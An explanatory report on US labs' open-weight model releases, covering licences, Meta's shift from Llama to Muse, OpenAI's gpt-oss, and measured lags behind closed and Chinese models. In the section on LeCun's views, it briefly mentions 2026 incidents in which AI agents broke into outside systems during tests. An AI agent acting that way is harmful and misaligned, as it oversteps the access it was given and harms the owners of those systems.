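# Will US frontier labs keep releasing competitive open-weight models?

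## What open-weight models are and how US labs released them up to 2024

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a modern language model, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its maker's products or a paid interface, which send the user's text to the maker's computers and return an answer. The US frontier labs, the companies whose models are at or near the best in the world, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They have disagreed for years about whether to publish weights, and some have changed their minds.

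### What a download allows

The practical difference between open and closed models is clearest when access stops. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). A software company in Dublin, for example, that had built its product on Fable 5 through the paid interface would have had to find another model at once. If it had built on downloaded weights, the file would still have been on its own servers, and neither the maker nor a government pressuring the maker could have switched it off remotely. Downloaded models also work offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a model small enough to fit on a phone, which East African farmers use to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal.

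A company that has the weights can also train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually takes far less data and computing than the original training. A hospital could fine-tune a downloaded model on its own records without the records leaving the building. Some makers of closed models also sell a form of fine-tuning, but they decide what to allow and keep the resulting model on their own machines.

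Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Because it needs only outputs, a rival can distil a closed model by buying access and collecting the answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. A lab that keeps its weights private can therefore still be imitated, though it has a chance to notice the imitator and close the account.

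### The dispute over "open source"

Companies often call their downloadable models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says most of them are not. In October 2024 it issued a separate definition for AI. The release-candidate text of *The Open Source AI Definition* lists four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Besides the weights, the definition calls for the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not call for the training data itself (BigDATAwire, 2024).

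That omission was the most contested part. Some critics wanted all training data published, since otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. The Open Source Initiative replied, in its answers to common questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because the law often lets developers train on data they may not pass on, such as medical records. The definition therefore requires developers to share whatever data they legally can, say where to get data that others can view or buy, and describe the rest in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

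Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Of these, only T5, an old model, came from a company that is now a frontier lab. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, their legal terms or both.

The dispute over whether Llama is open source began before the AI definition. In July 2023 Meta described Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source LLM", a description that The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) rejected. Under the licence, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use Llama 2 to train other language models, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023). A separate policy banned certain uses. The Open Source Initiative's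 *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* judged these terms against the older definition for software, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. It accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The organisation found the terms for Llama 3 worse, and its follow-up, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, objected that newer versions also excluded people in the European Union.

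The Initiative seems plainly right about the wording. Meta's best defence is that very few companies have 700 million monthly users, so that clause affected almost nobody. But the ban on training other models and the list of forbidden uses applied to everyone who downloaded Llama.

Licences have since become looser, but disclosure about data has hardly changed. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) found OSI-approved licences on half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report. But none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined in August 2026 came with the data recipe the AI definition requires. Mozilla does cite a fuller release, by a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together. For prominent models, "open" now means little more than downloadable. The Initiative objects that people who build on such models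 inherit design choices they cannot see or revisit. A business that wants to run a model on its own machines may not mind, and open weights are the realistic standard for what American labs will publish.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether US frontier labs will keep releasing competitive open-weight models runs together three things that can have different answers:

1. Do the labs publish any weights at all?
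2. Do they publish models that rival the best open-weight models from anyone, including Chinese companies?
3. Do they publish their own best model?

From February 2024, Google published the weights of a family of small models called Gemma while keeping Gemini, its flagship, closed. It therefore counted as an open lab if the test was releasing any weights, but not if the test was releasing its best model. A lab can also practise delayed release, publishing a model's weights only once it has a stronger closed model on offer. Whether those releases rival the best open models depends largely on how long the lab waits. For a while in 2024, Meta released weights, including those of its best model, and its releases rivalled the best open models. OpenAI, which had published its best language model in 2019, met none of these three tests.

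### How OpenAI closed its models

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. At first it published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. According to Georgetown University's CSET, OpenAI then released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November.

OpenAI published its findings when it released the full model. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the medium one. OpenAI cited the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI had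 seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. By CSET's account, several outside researchers rebuilt GPT-2 in whole or in part that year while OpenAI was withholding the full model, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3 in 2020 and instead sold access through a paid interface. Its launch post said the revenue would help cover its costs. The post also gave a safety reason, which OpenAI later repeated in a comment to a US government agency on open weights. OpenAI could respond to misuse of the interface by changing who had access, whereas with a published model "access cannot be adjusted". Both reasons favored keeping the model closed, so the decision alone cannot show which mattered more. Arguments about the motives of closed labs have involved the same ambiguity ever since. GPT-3's successors stayed closed too, and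 OpenAI published no further weights for a general-purpose language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Meta's case for Llama

In February 2023, Meta, by contrast, offered the weights of the first Llama to researchers who applied for them, and within weeks copies were circulating online. The license for Llama 2, released that July, allowed most commercial use. A year later Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was Meta's strongest model at the time. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

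Zuckerberg first argued that Meta's products would need the best AI available. He did not want to get it from a competitor who could dictate what Meta built. His letter gave the example of Apple, whose rules and fees constrain Meta's phone apps.

Zuckerberg had a separate reason for giving the model away rather than just owning it. If Meta alone used Llama, he argued, the model would fare no better than the closed versions of the Unix operating system, which lost out to the freely shared Linux. If thousands of other companies used it, they would write tools for it, make it cheaper to run and adapt their chips to it, and Meta would benefit from that work. As a precedent, he pointed to Meta's server and data centre designs. Meta had published them and suppliers had standardised on them, which, according to the letter, had saved the company billions of dollars.

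On this account, Meta would lose little by releasing its models openly. Competition was so close that giving away any one model would not give rivals a large advantage. Meta also earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so in Zuckerberg's words "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would a closed provider's (quoted in Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

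The last part of the case concerned safety. Outsiders can examine and test a published model, so they should find its faults sooner, as they have with open-source software. Zuckerberg also expected that large institutions could limit deliberate misuse by small bad actors, because they would run capable models on more computing power.

The business arguments are persuasive for Meta in 2024, but each depends on a circumstance that could change. The revenue argument stops applying once Meta sells access to a model. The ecosystem argument holds only if other companies build on Llama rather than another free model. The comparison with software security looks weaker. When an outsider finds a bug in open-source code, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it. But researchers can only partly interpret a model's weights, and its developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded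 and altered.

Zuckerberg had left open the possibility that Meta would withhold some models. Nolan recalls Zuckerberg saying on a 2024 podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish a model. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

### LeCun's argument and the reply to it

Yann LeCun, the most prominent scientific advocate of open models, was also at Meta, where he was chief AI scientist during the Llama years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs and professor at New York University. AMI Labs is a startup that aims to build AI systems that understand the physical world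 (Fortune, 2025).

LeCun's case is more political than Zuckerberg's. He made it most fully in a speech at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes the speech. LeCun argued that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that before long they will get nearly all of it that way. Every assistant is biased, he said, so if a handful of companies in the United States and China own them all, those companies will shape what everyone else reads, harming languages, cultures and democracy. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, but they could fine-tune one if someone published a good one. He therefore wants the shared base to be open, so that people have a choice of assistants, which he thinks they need for the same reason they need a choice of newspapers. He also expects the market to favor open models,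 as it did when Linux on ordinary hardware displaced the proprietary systems that ran the early web.

LeCun argues that people who would restrict access to AI because of its dangers greatly overstate those dangers, and he compares limits on AI with limits on the printing press. His fellow laureates Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about the technology. LeCun was still dismissing such fears in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, where he blamed that year's incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems on badly designed test environments and called them "totally preventable". On November 22, 2026, he criticized Amodei by name, writing that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers" so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Yann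 LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. He was responding to a video that the technology blog CellCog traced to a Senate hearing in July 2023, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). At that hearing, Amodei said that a company running its own model can monitor users and cut them off, but can do neither once it releases the model.

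In the July 2026 statement, Amodei had already answered the charge of seeking a ban. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Constantin (2026) noted that month, in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, that Anthropic was nonetheless the only major lab that had not signed an industry letter supporting open weights. Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse may well be true in biology, since someone with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Nobody can withdraw weights after publishing them, either. He proposes testing every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and basing the release decision on the results.

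This reply doesn't refute LeCun's political argument, because a world in which three or four companies filter everyone's information would be bad even if Amodei is right about viruses. It is a stronger objection to LeCun's claim that the dangers are overblown. His confidence is based partly on his view that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge. But in the UN speech he granted that they can invent new things in mathematics and coding, and coding is the skill that matters for cyberattacks. His explanation of the 2026 incidents also fits closed models better than open ones. If careless operators were at fault, a lab can discipline its own operators, but it can't discipline everyone who downloads public weights. In his September 2023 statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun himself said that the case for openness "doesn't mean that every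 model can or should be open sourced".

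## How US companies choose which models to release

When a company publishes a model's weights, it loses control over who sells the model. Other companies can run the model on their own servers and charge for access, and because they didn't pay for the training, they can charge less than the developer. Seven hosting companies, including Groq and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day it came out, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and paid API access, so if they published their best models, they would be competing with cheaper copies of their own products. Rivals could also copy or build on the technology, which Nolan (2025) cites as a commercial reason most leading labs keep their models private.

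Releasing a weaker model costs a lab much less revenue than releasing its best one. Customers who want the best model will keep paying for access, so a lab that sells access can afford to publish a small or old model.

Some companies earn their money from things people need in order to use a model. If good models are free, more businesses run them, and those businesses buy more chips from Nvidia and rent more servers from Amazon. Economists call two goods complements when a lower price for one leads people to buy more of the other. Advertising is a looser case, but Zuckerberg relied on it in 2024 when he argued that Meta could give Llama away without losing revenue. Companies like these can afford to publish their best models, but they won't necessarily do so. Meta stopped in 2025 even though it could still afford to continue.

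### Meta's retreat and return

Meta's last big Llama release, Llama 4 in April 2025, was widely seen as a dud (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta later admitted that it had raised the model's published scores by testing special versions it never released. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

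In his July 30, 2025 memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that a free society should still empower people as much as possible. He had also allowed for exceptions in 2024, but at that time he presented open release as Meta's general policy. The memo left Meta free to decide model by model.

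Meta's next model was closed. *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated April 8, 2026, presented it as the first in a new family of models from Wang's unit. People could use it in Meta's own apps, and a few partners could try it through a paid-style interface in private preview. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark even less accessible than its rivals' closed models, which any developer could buy. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

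Wang gave a safety reason in June. He told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had raised several serious risks early in training, above all in biology, the trade site telecomlive reported. He said other labs were running into the same problem as their models grew.

On July 9, 2026, Meta began selling developers access to Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had charged businesses for one of its AI models (Quartz, 2026). It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. From then on, Meta too could lose sales by publishing a model's weights, although those sales were tiny next to its advertising revenue.

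A month later, on August 10, Meta moved back toward open models by releasing Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, which it had distilled from the larger, closed Muse Spark. It also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. The same day Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. It made a modest commitment that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that the new unit was running.

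The reasons he gave were mostly political. He argued that the main danger of superintelligence is that a few companies or governments will control it, and that the remedy is to spread it widely so that people can check one another. He also wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open models, which he expected to make up a large share of AI use worldwide. He thought American labs were at a disadvantage because they face more restrictions on training data than foreign labs do. He asked the US government to loosen those restrictions and opposed blocking Americans from using foreign open models.

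Nolan suggested less lofty motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness might help it regain momentum, reassure investors and win support in Washington. These explanations can all be true at once. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing its models and a greater need to stand out.

Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, but that customers always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a reason to wait a couple of months before publishing a model's weights, which helps to explain what Meta did next.

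That is roughly what happened. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two closed models on October 12, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable. Muse Spark Open, which released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, came out three days later, 66 days after Meta promised it. Muse Spark 1.2 itself had launched sometime between July 9, when version 1.1 went on sale, and August 10, so its weights came out 66 to 98 days after its launch. In that time it went from Meta's best model to an older one, behind both Muse Wonder and a version 1.3.

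This assumes that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2, which Meta did not state outright in its release post. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it very probably is. Some observers suspected that Meta had published a damaged version of a newer model, since the release came after 1.3. Lambert thinks it more likely that Meta gave 1.2 extra safety training, which lowered its score on a widely used index of model performance by about one point. The promise in August is consistent with this, as is the file name of the promotional image in Meta's post, which contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

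### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Wang soon said that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting). He also said that he expects open models to dominate the industry and that the center of their development must stay in the United States.

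This goes further than his explanation in June. A biological risk in one model is a reason to hold back that model until the problem is fixed, but the policy "We generally keep our best model closed" would apply even to a model that passed every test.

It is hard to tell from one release whether safety or competition matters more. The extra safety training for Muse Spark Open must have taken some time, which would explain part of the delay. Muse Wonder will be a clearer test. If Meta publishes the weights as soon as it has a version that meets its safety criteria, even with no successor on sale, then safety was probably the real obstacle, but if it waits for a stronger closed model again, competition is the better explanation. According to the essay, Meta's independent directors can now approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. That change could matter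 here, but the directors have no mandate to make Meta publish a model that passes.

Kitson contrasts Meta's policy with an essay in which Zuckerberg warned that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. That seems a little unfair, because Zuckerberg was worried about labs that keep powerful models "for themselves", whereas Meta sells access to Muse Wonder. A fairer objection is to the line "we want everyone to have access to the best models" in Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier, the company had launched a better model and kept its weights private.

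Meta's commercial reasons for keeping its best model closed are likely to grow. Zuckerberg expects Muse, Meta's personal agent that carries out tasks for its user, to earn more per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). If he is right, Meta's best model will make a major product better than its competitors, and releasing its weights would help them catch up.

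### What the Muse licence takes back

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It wrote a special licence for the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta describes this licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free. Lambert, who went through the terms, lists these restrictions:

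- A company that uses the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta.
- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Users must accept Meta's list of permitted uses.
- The same terms cover modified versions of the model and the text it produces.

Companies may use the model for internal research and applications.

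The revenue limit is much tighter than Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users, since many companies earn $240 million a year. Lambert explains that other makers of open models have adopted similar limits to claim a share of what hosting companies earn from reselling access. Such a licence reduces the cost of openness for the maker, because large hosts that would otherwise compete with Meta at no charge have to negotiate, while small developers still get the model free.

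Meta's conditions on what others may do with Muse's outputs are in tension with Zuckerberg's essay from two months earlier, in which he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert says it is legally unclear whether developers can safely use the outputs as training data.

Lambert expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He notes that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. He still thinks the terms are an unnecessary risk for Meta as it tries to win developers back, and this seems right. Meta argued for openness in 2024 on the grounds that outsiders would build tools around Llama, but Muse's licence gives cautious companies a reason to build around a model with a standard licence instead.

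### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement a year before Meta. On August 5, 2025, it published gpt-oss in sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the larger model runs on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a good laptop. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini and the smaller one performed about as well as o3-mini, two of the company's cheaper closed models. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. Some customers who had been paying for o4-mini could now run a free substitute, but anyone who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay.

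Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the company's open models "complementary to the other products that we release". Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, observed that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components, so the release revealed none of the techniques behind its closed models. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this approach removes any risk to a lab's core business while giving developers something useful.

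Competition from China seems to have prompted OpenAI to release gpt-oss. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. When gpt-oss came out, he said he was excited for people to build on open models made in the United States. OpenAI nonetheless declined to publish comparisons between gpt-oss and Chinese open models.

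Altman gave another motive in an email to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. He wrote that an open release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, posted the passage.

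The email is good evidence of how Altman thought about openness in 2022, since he was writing privately to people who could approve the plan. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, and by August 2025 several Chinese companies had already published strong models, so it was too late to discourage them. Still, a free model takes users and investors away from rivals only if it is about as good as what they offer. A lab that released models for that purpose would want them to keep up with other open models, and would have to replace them as they aged.

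OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss that competes with the leading open models. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a specialised version of its two gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify harmful content. When Lambert surveyed the field in October 2026, he credited the American recovery to Meta and a startup called Reflection, and wrote that without their new models more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one. Any newer open model from OpenAI would therefore have ranked below those Chinese models.

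### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google keeps Gemini closed and publishes only the smaller Gemma models, even though it should gain from free models in all the ways described above. It earns money from advertising, rents out cloud servers and designs its own AI chips. The largest version of Gemma 3, from March 2025, had 27 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Muse Spark Open. Google probably keeps Gemini closed because it also sells access to it and uses it to improve Search and its other products, and would lose more by helping rivals in these markets than it would gain in cloud rentals. Gemma attracts developers to Google's tools without threatening its business there.

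Musk's company xAI releases the weights of its old models. It released Grok-1 in March 2024, a few months after launching the model, and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Musk described Grok 2.5 as xAI's best model of the previous year and said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. A year's delay makes a release far less useful than Meta's delay of two or three months, because by then other companies will have published better models for free.

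Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. It sells access to its models and has no other business that would benefit from giving them away, so its commercial and safety motives are as hard to tell apart as OpenAI's were with GPT-3.

### Amazon, Nvidia and other American builders

The most capable American open models need not come from the frontier labs. Several other organizations build them, and most have less to lose.

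| Builder | Main source of money | Open-weight release | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Retail and cloud servers | Ergo (December 2026) | Customers who run and adapt models on its servers |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | More demand for chips |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud servers | Phi series of small models (since 2023) | Developers who use its tools and servers |
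| AI2 | Donations and grants | Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Models that scientists can study in full |
| Reflection | Investors | Beam (October 2026) | A position as the American alternative to Chinese open models |

Amazon released its open model Ergo on December 1, and it beat the other American open models on all seven coding tests that Amazon reported. Amazon says customers want control of their AI, either by running a model on their own hardware or by training it further on their own data (Amazon, 2026). It didn't mention that many of those customers will rent the hardware from Amazon. The company also sells access to other developers' models through its cloud, so it earns something whichever model a customer picks. It can therefore publish a strong model at little cost to itself.

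Nvidia's incentive is the most direct, because most companies that download an open model will run it on Nvidia chips. Open models also help keep thousands of smaller buyers in the market. If a few companies like Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, came to run nearly all AI, Nvidia would have fewer and more powerful customers. But Nvidia benefits from good open models whoever makes them, so it doesn't necessarily have a reason to build the best one itself. In Amazon's comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored far below the leading open models.

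Microsoft resembles Google on a smaller scale. It has published its small Phi models for years, but it kept the weights private for MAI-1-preview, its first large language model built entirely in-house, which it launched in August 2025. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a Seattle nonprofit, has no sales to protect. It publishes its training data and code along with the weights because its purpose is to let researchers examine how a model was made. However, it cannot afford to train models on the scale of Meta or Amazon.

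Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the startup Reflection in 2024. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion, in a round led by Nvidia, to build open models that could rival China's. It hopes to earn money from large companies and governments that want to build on models they control. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. This supports Reflection's plan, since it means an American company can attract many users without having the best open model in the world. But Reflection's commitment to openness is untested, because Beam is its first model. Meta was most open when it had little model revenue to protect, and if Reflection succeeded in selling its models, it would face the same temptation to keep the best one for paying customers.

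## How far American open models trail closed and Chinese models

Many American companies now publish weights, but their models may not be good enough to compete. Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by capability lag, the number of months between when a closed model first reached a certain score and when an open-weight model matched it.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one score. For each of the 23 models that had set a new open-weight record by June 2026, it measures how much earlier the first closed model to do as well was released. The longest lag was 297 days, or 9.8 months, between Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus on March 4, 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's publication of the weights for DeepSeek V3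 on December 26, 2024. The shortest was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model's measured lag can depend on the tests used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored DeepSeek V3 on four tests that were popular when it came out. V3 scored 94.1, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so V3 was about seven and a half months behind on those tests.

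### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, based on its own index of scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It treated the two as level if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. That test is lenient, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

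*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks at individual models instead of an average. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. A model's lag is shortest on release day, whereas Epoch's average also includes the weeks before the next open release.

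The measured gap depends even more on whether developers can see the test. Ihle (2026) compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions stay secret. The lag on each benchmark is the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 50%, and an open model passing it. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI thinks makers of open models plausibly do this more aggressively. Hosting problems may also explain part of the difference. To keep the questions from leaking, people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Still, the private results are probably closer to what a customer would notice, because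 customers' work doesn't come from a published list of questions.

The lag also varies by skill. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's own tests, even though this model holds the 2.2-month record. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI found the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking tasks. When British and American government testers evaluated hacking ability in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

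Much of the apparent catching up by open models has been in coding. Doubleword's *Prediction* compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown moderately. In June 2026, Doubleword extended a falling trend line and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

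All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its maker has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They also suggest that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If so, Ergo caught up in December with a level that Anthropic had reached internally more than nine months earlier. Open-weight developers also take time to release a model after training it, so a comparison of in-house models would show a smaller gap than that. But as Epoch points out, leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, so the true lag is probably larger than the published figures.

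### One model, several answers

Amazon published results for Ergo alongside those of its rivals, and the ranking changes a lot from test to test. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Muse Spark Open | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 56.6 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 5.1 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
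| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public, science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 1.0 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private test, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 28.1 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 1.2 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Ergo and Kimi both beat the two closed models on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo gets less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's score. Ergo isn't necessarily years behind, because closed models have improved so fast at this kind of work that a model a few months behind can score less than half as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored only 6.3 on the same test.

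Amazon's private coding test fits Ihle's finding. Claude Opus 5.5 is three points behind Ergo on DeepSWE but 20 points ahead on AI SWE. Ergo also beats Kimi on both private tests in the table but loses to it on all three public ones. Amazon considers its private tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training. But it drew the tasks from its own businesses and presumably built Ergo for similar work. A private test run by someone else would be better evidence that Ergo is stronger than Kimi.

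Lambert warns in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that an average across tests can hide one result that differs dramatically from the rest. For a company choosing a model, the result on the test closest to its own work is more useful than any overall lag.

### How Chinese models overtook Llama

In July 2024 the best open model was American. When it came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, much closer than Ergo was in December 2026.

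China took the lead that December, when DeepSeek V3 passed the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI introduced the first well-known model of this kind. Alibaba was publishing its Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough to run cheaply almost anywhere. It released Qwen3 in April 2025, the same month as Meta's disappointing Llama 4. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July.

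Moonshot has since come closest to the frontier. Kimi K3, from July 2026, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called it the strongest challenge from an open model since R1. Willison noted that when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on that index.

Use shifted more sharply than performance. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the fine-tuned versions uploaded there. It also used data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, to measure how much text each open model processed.

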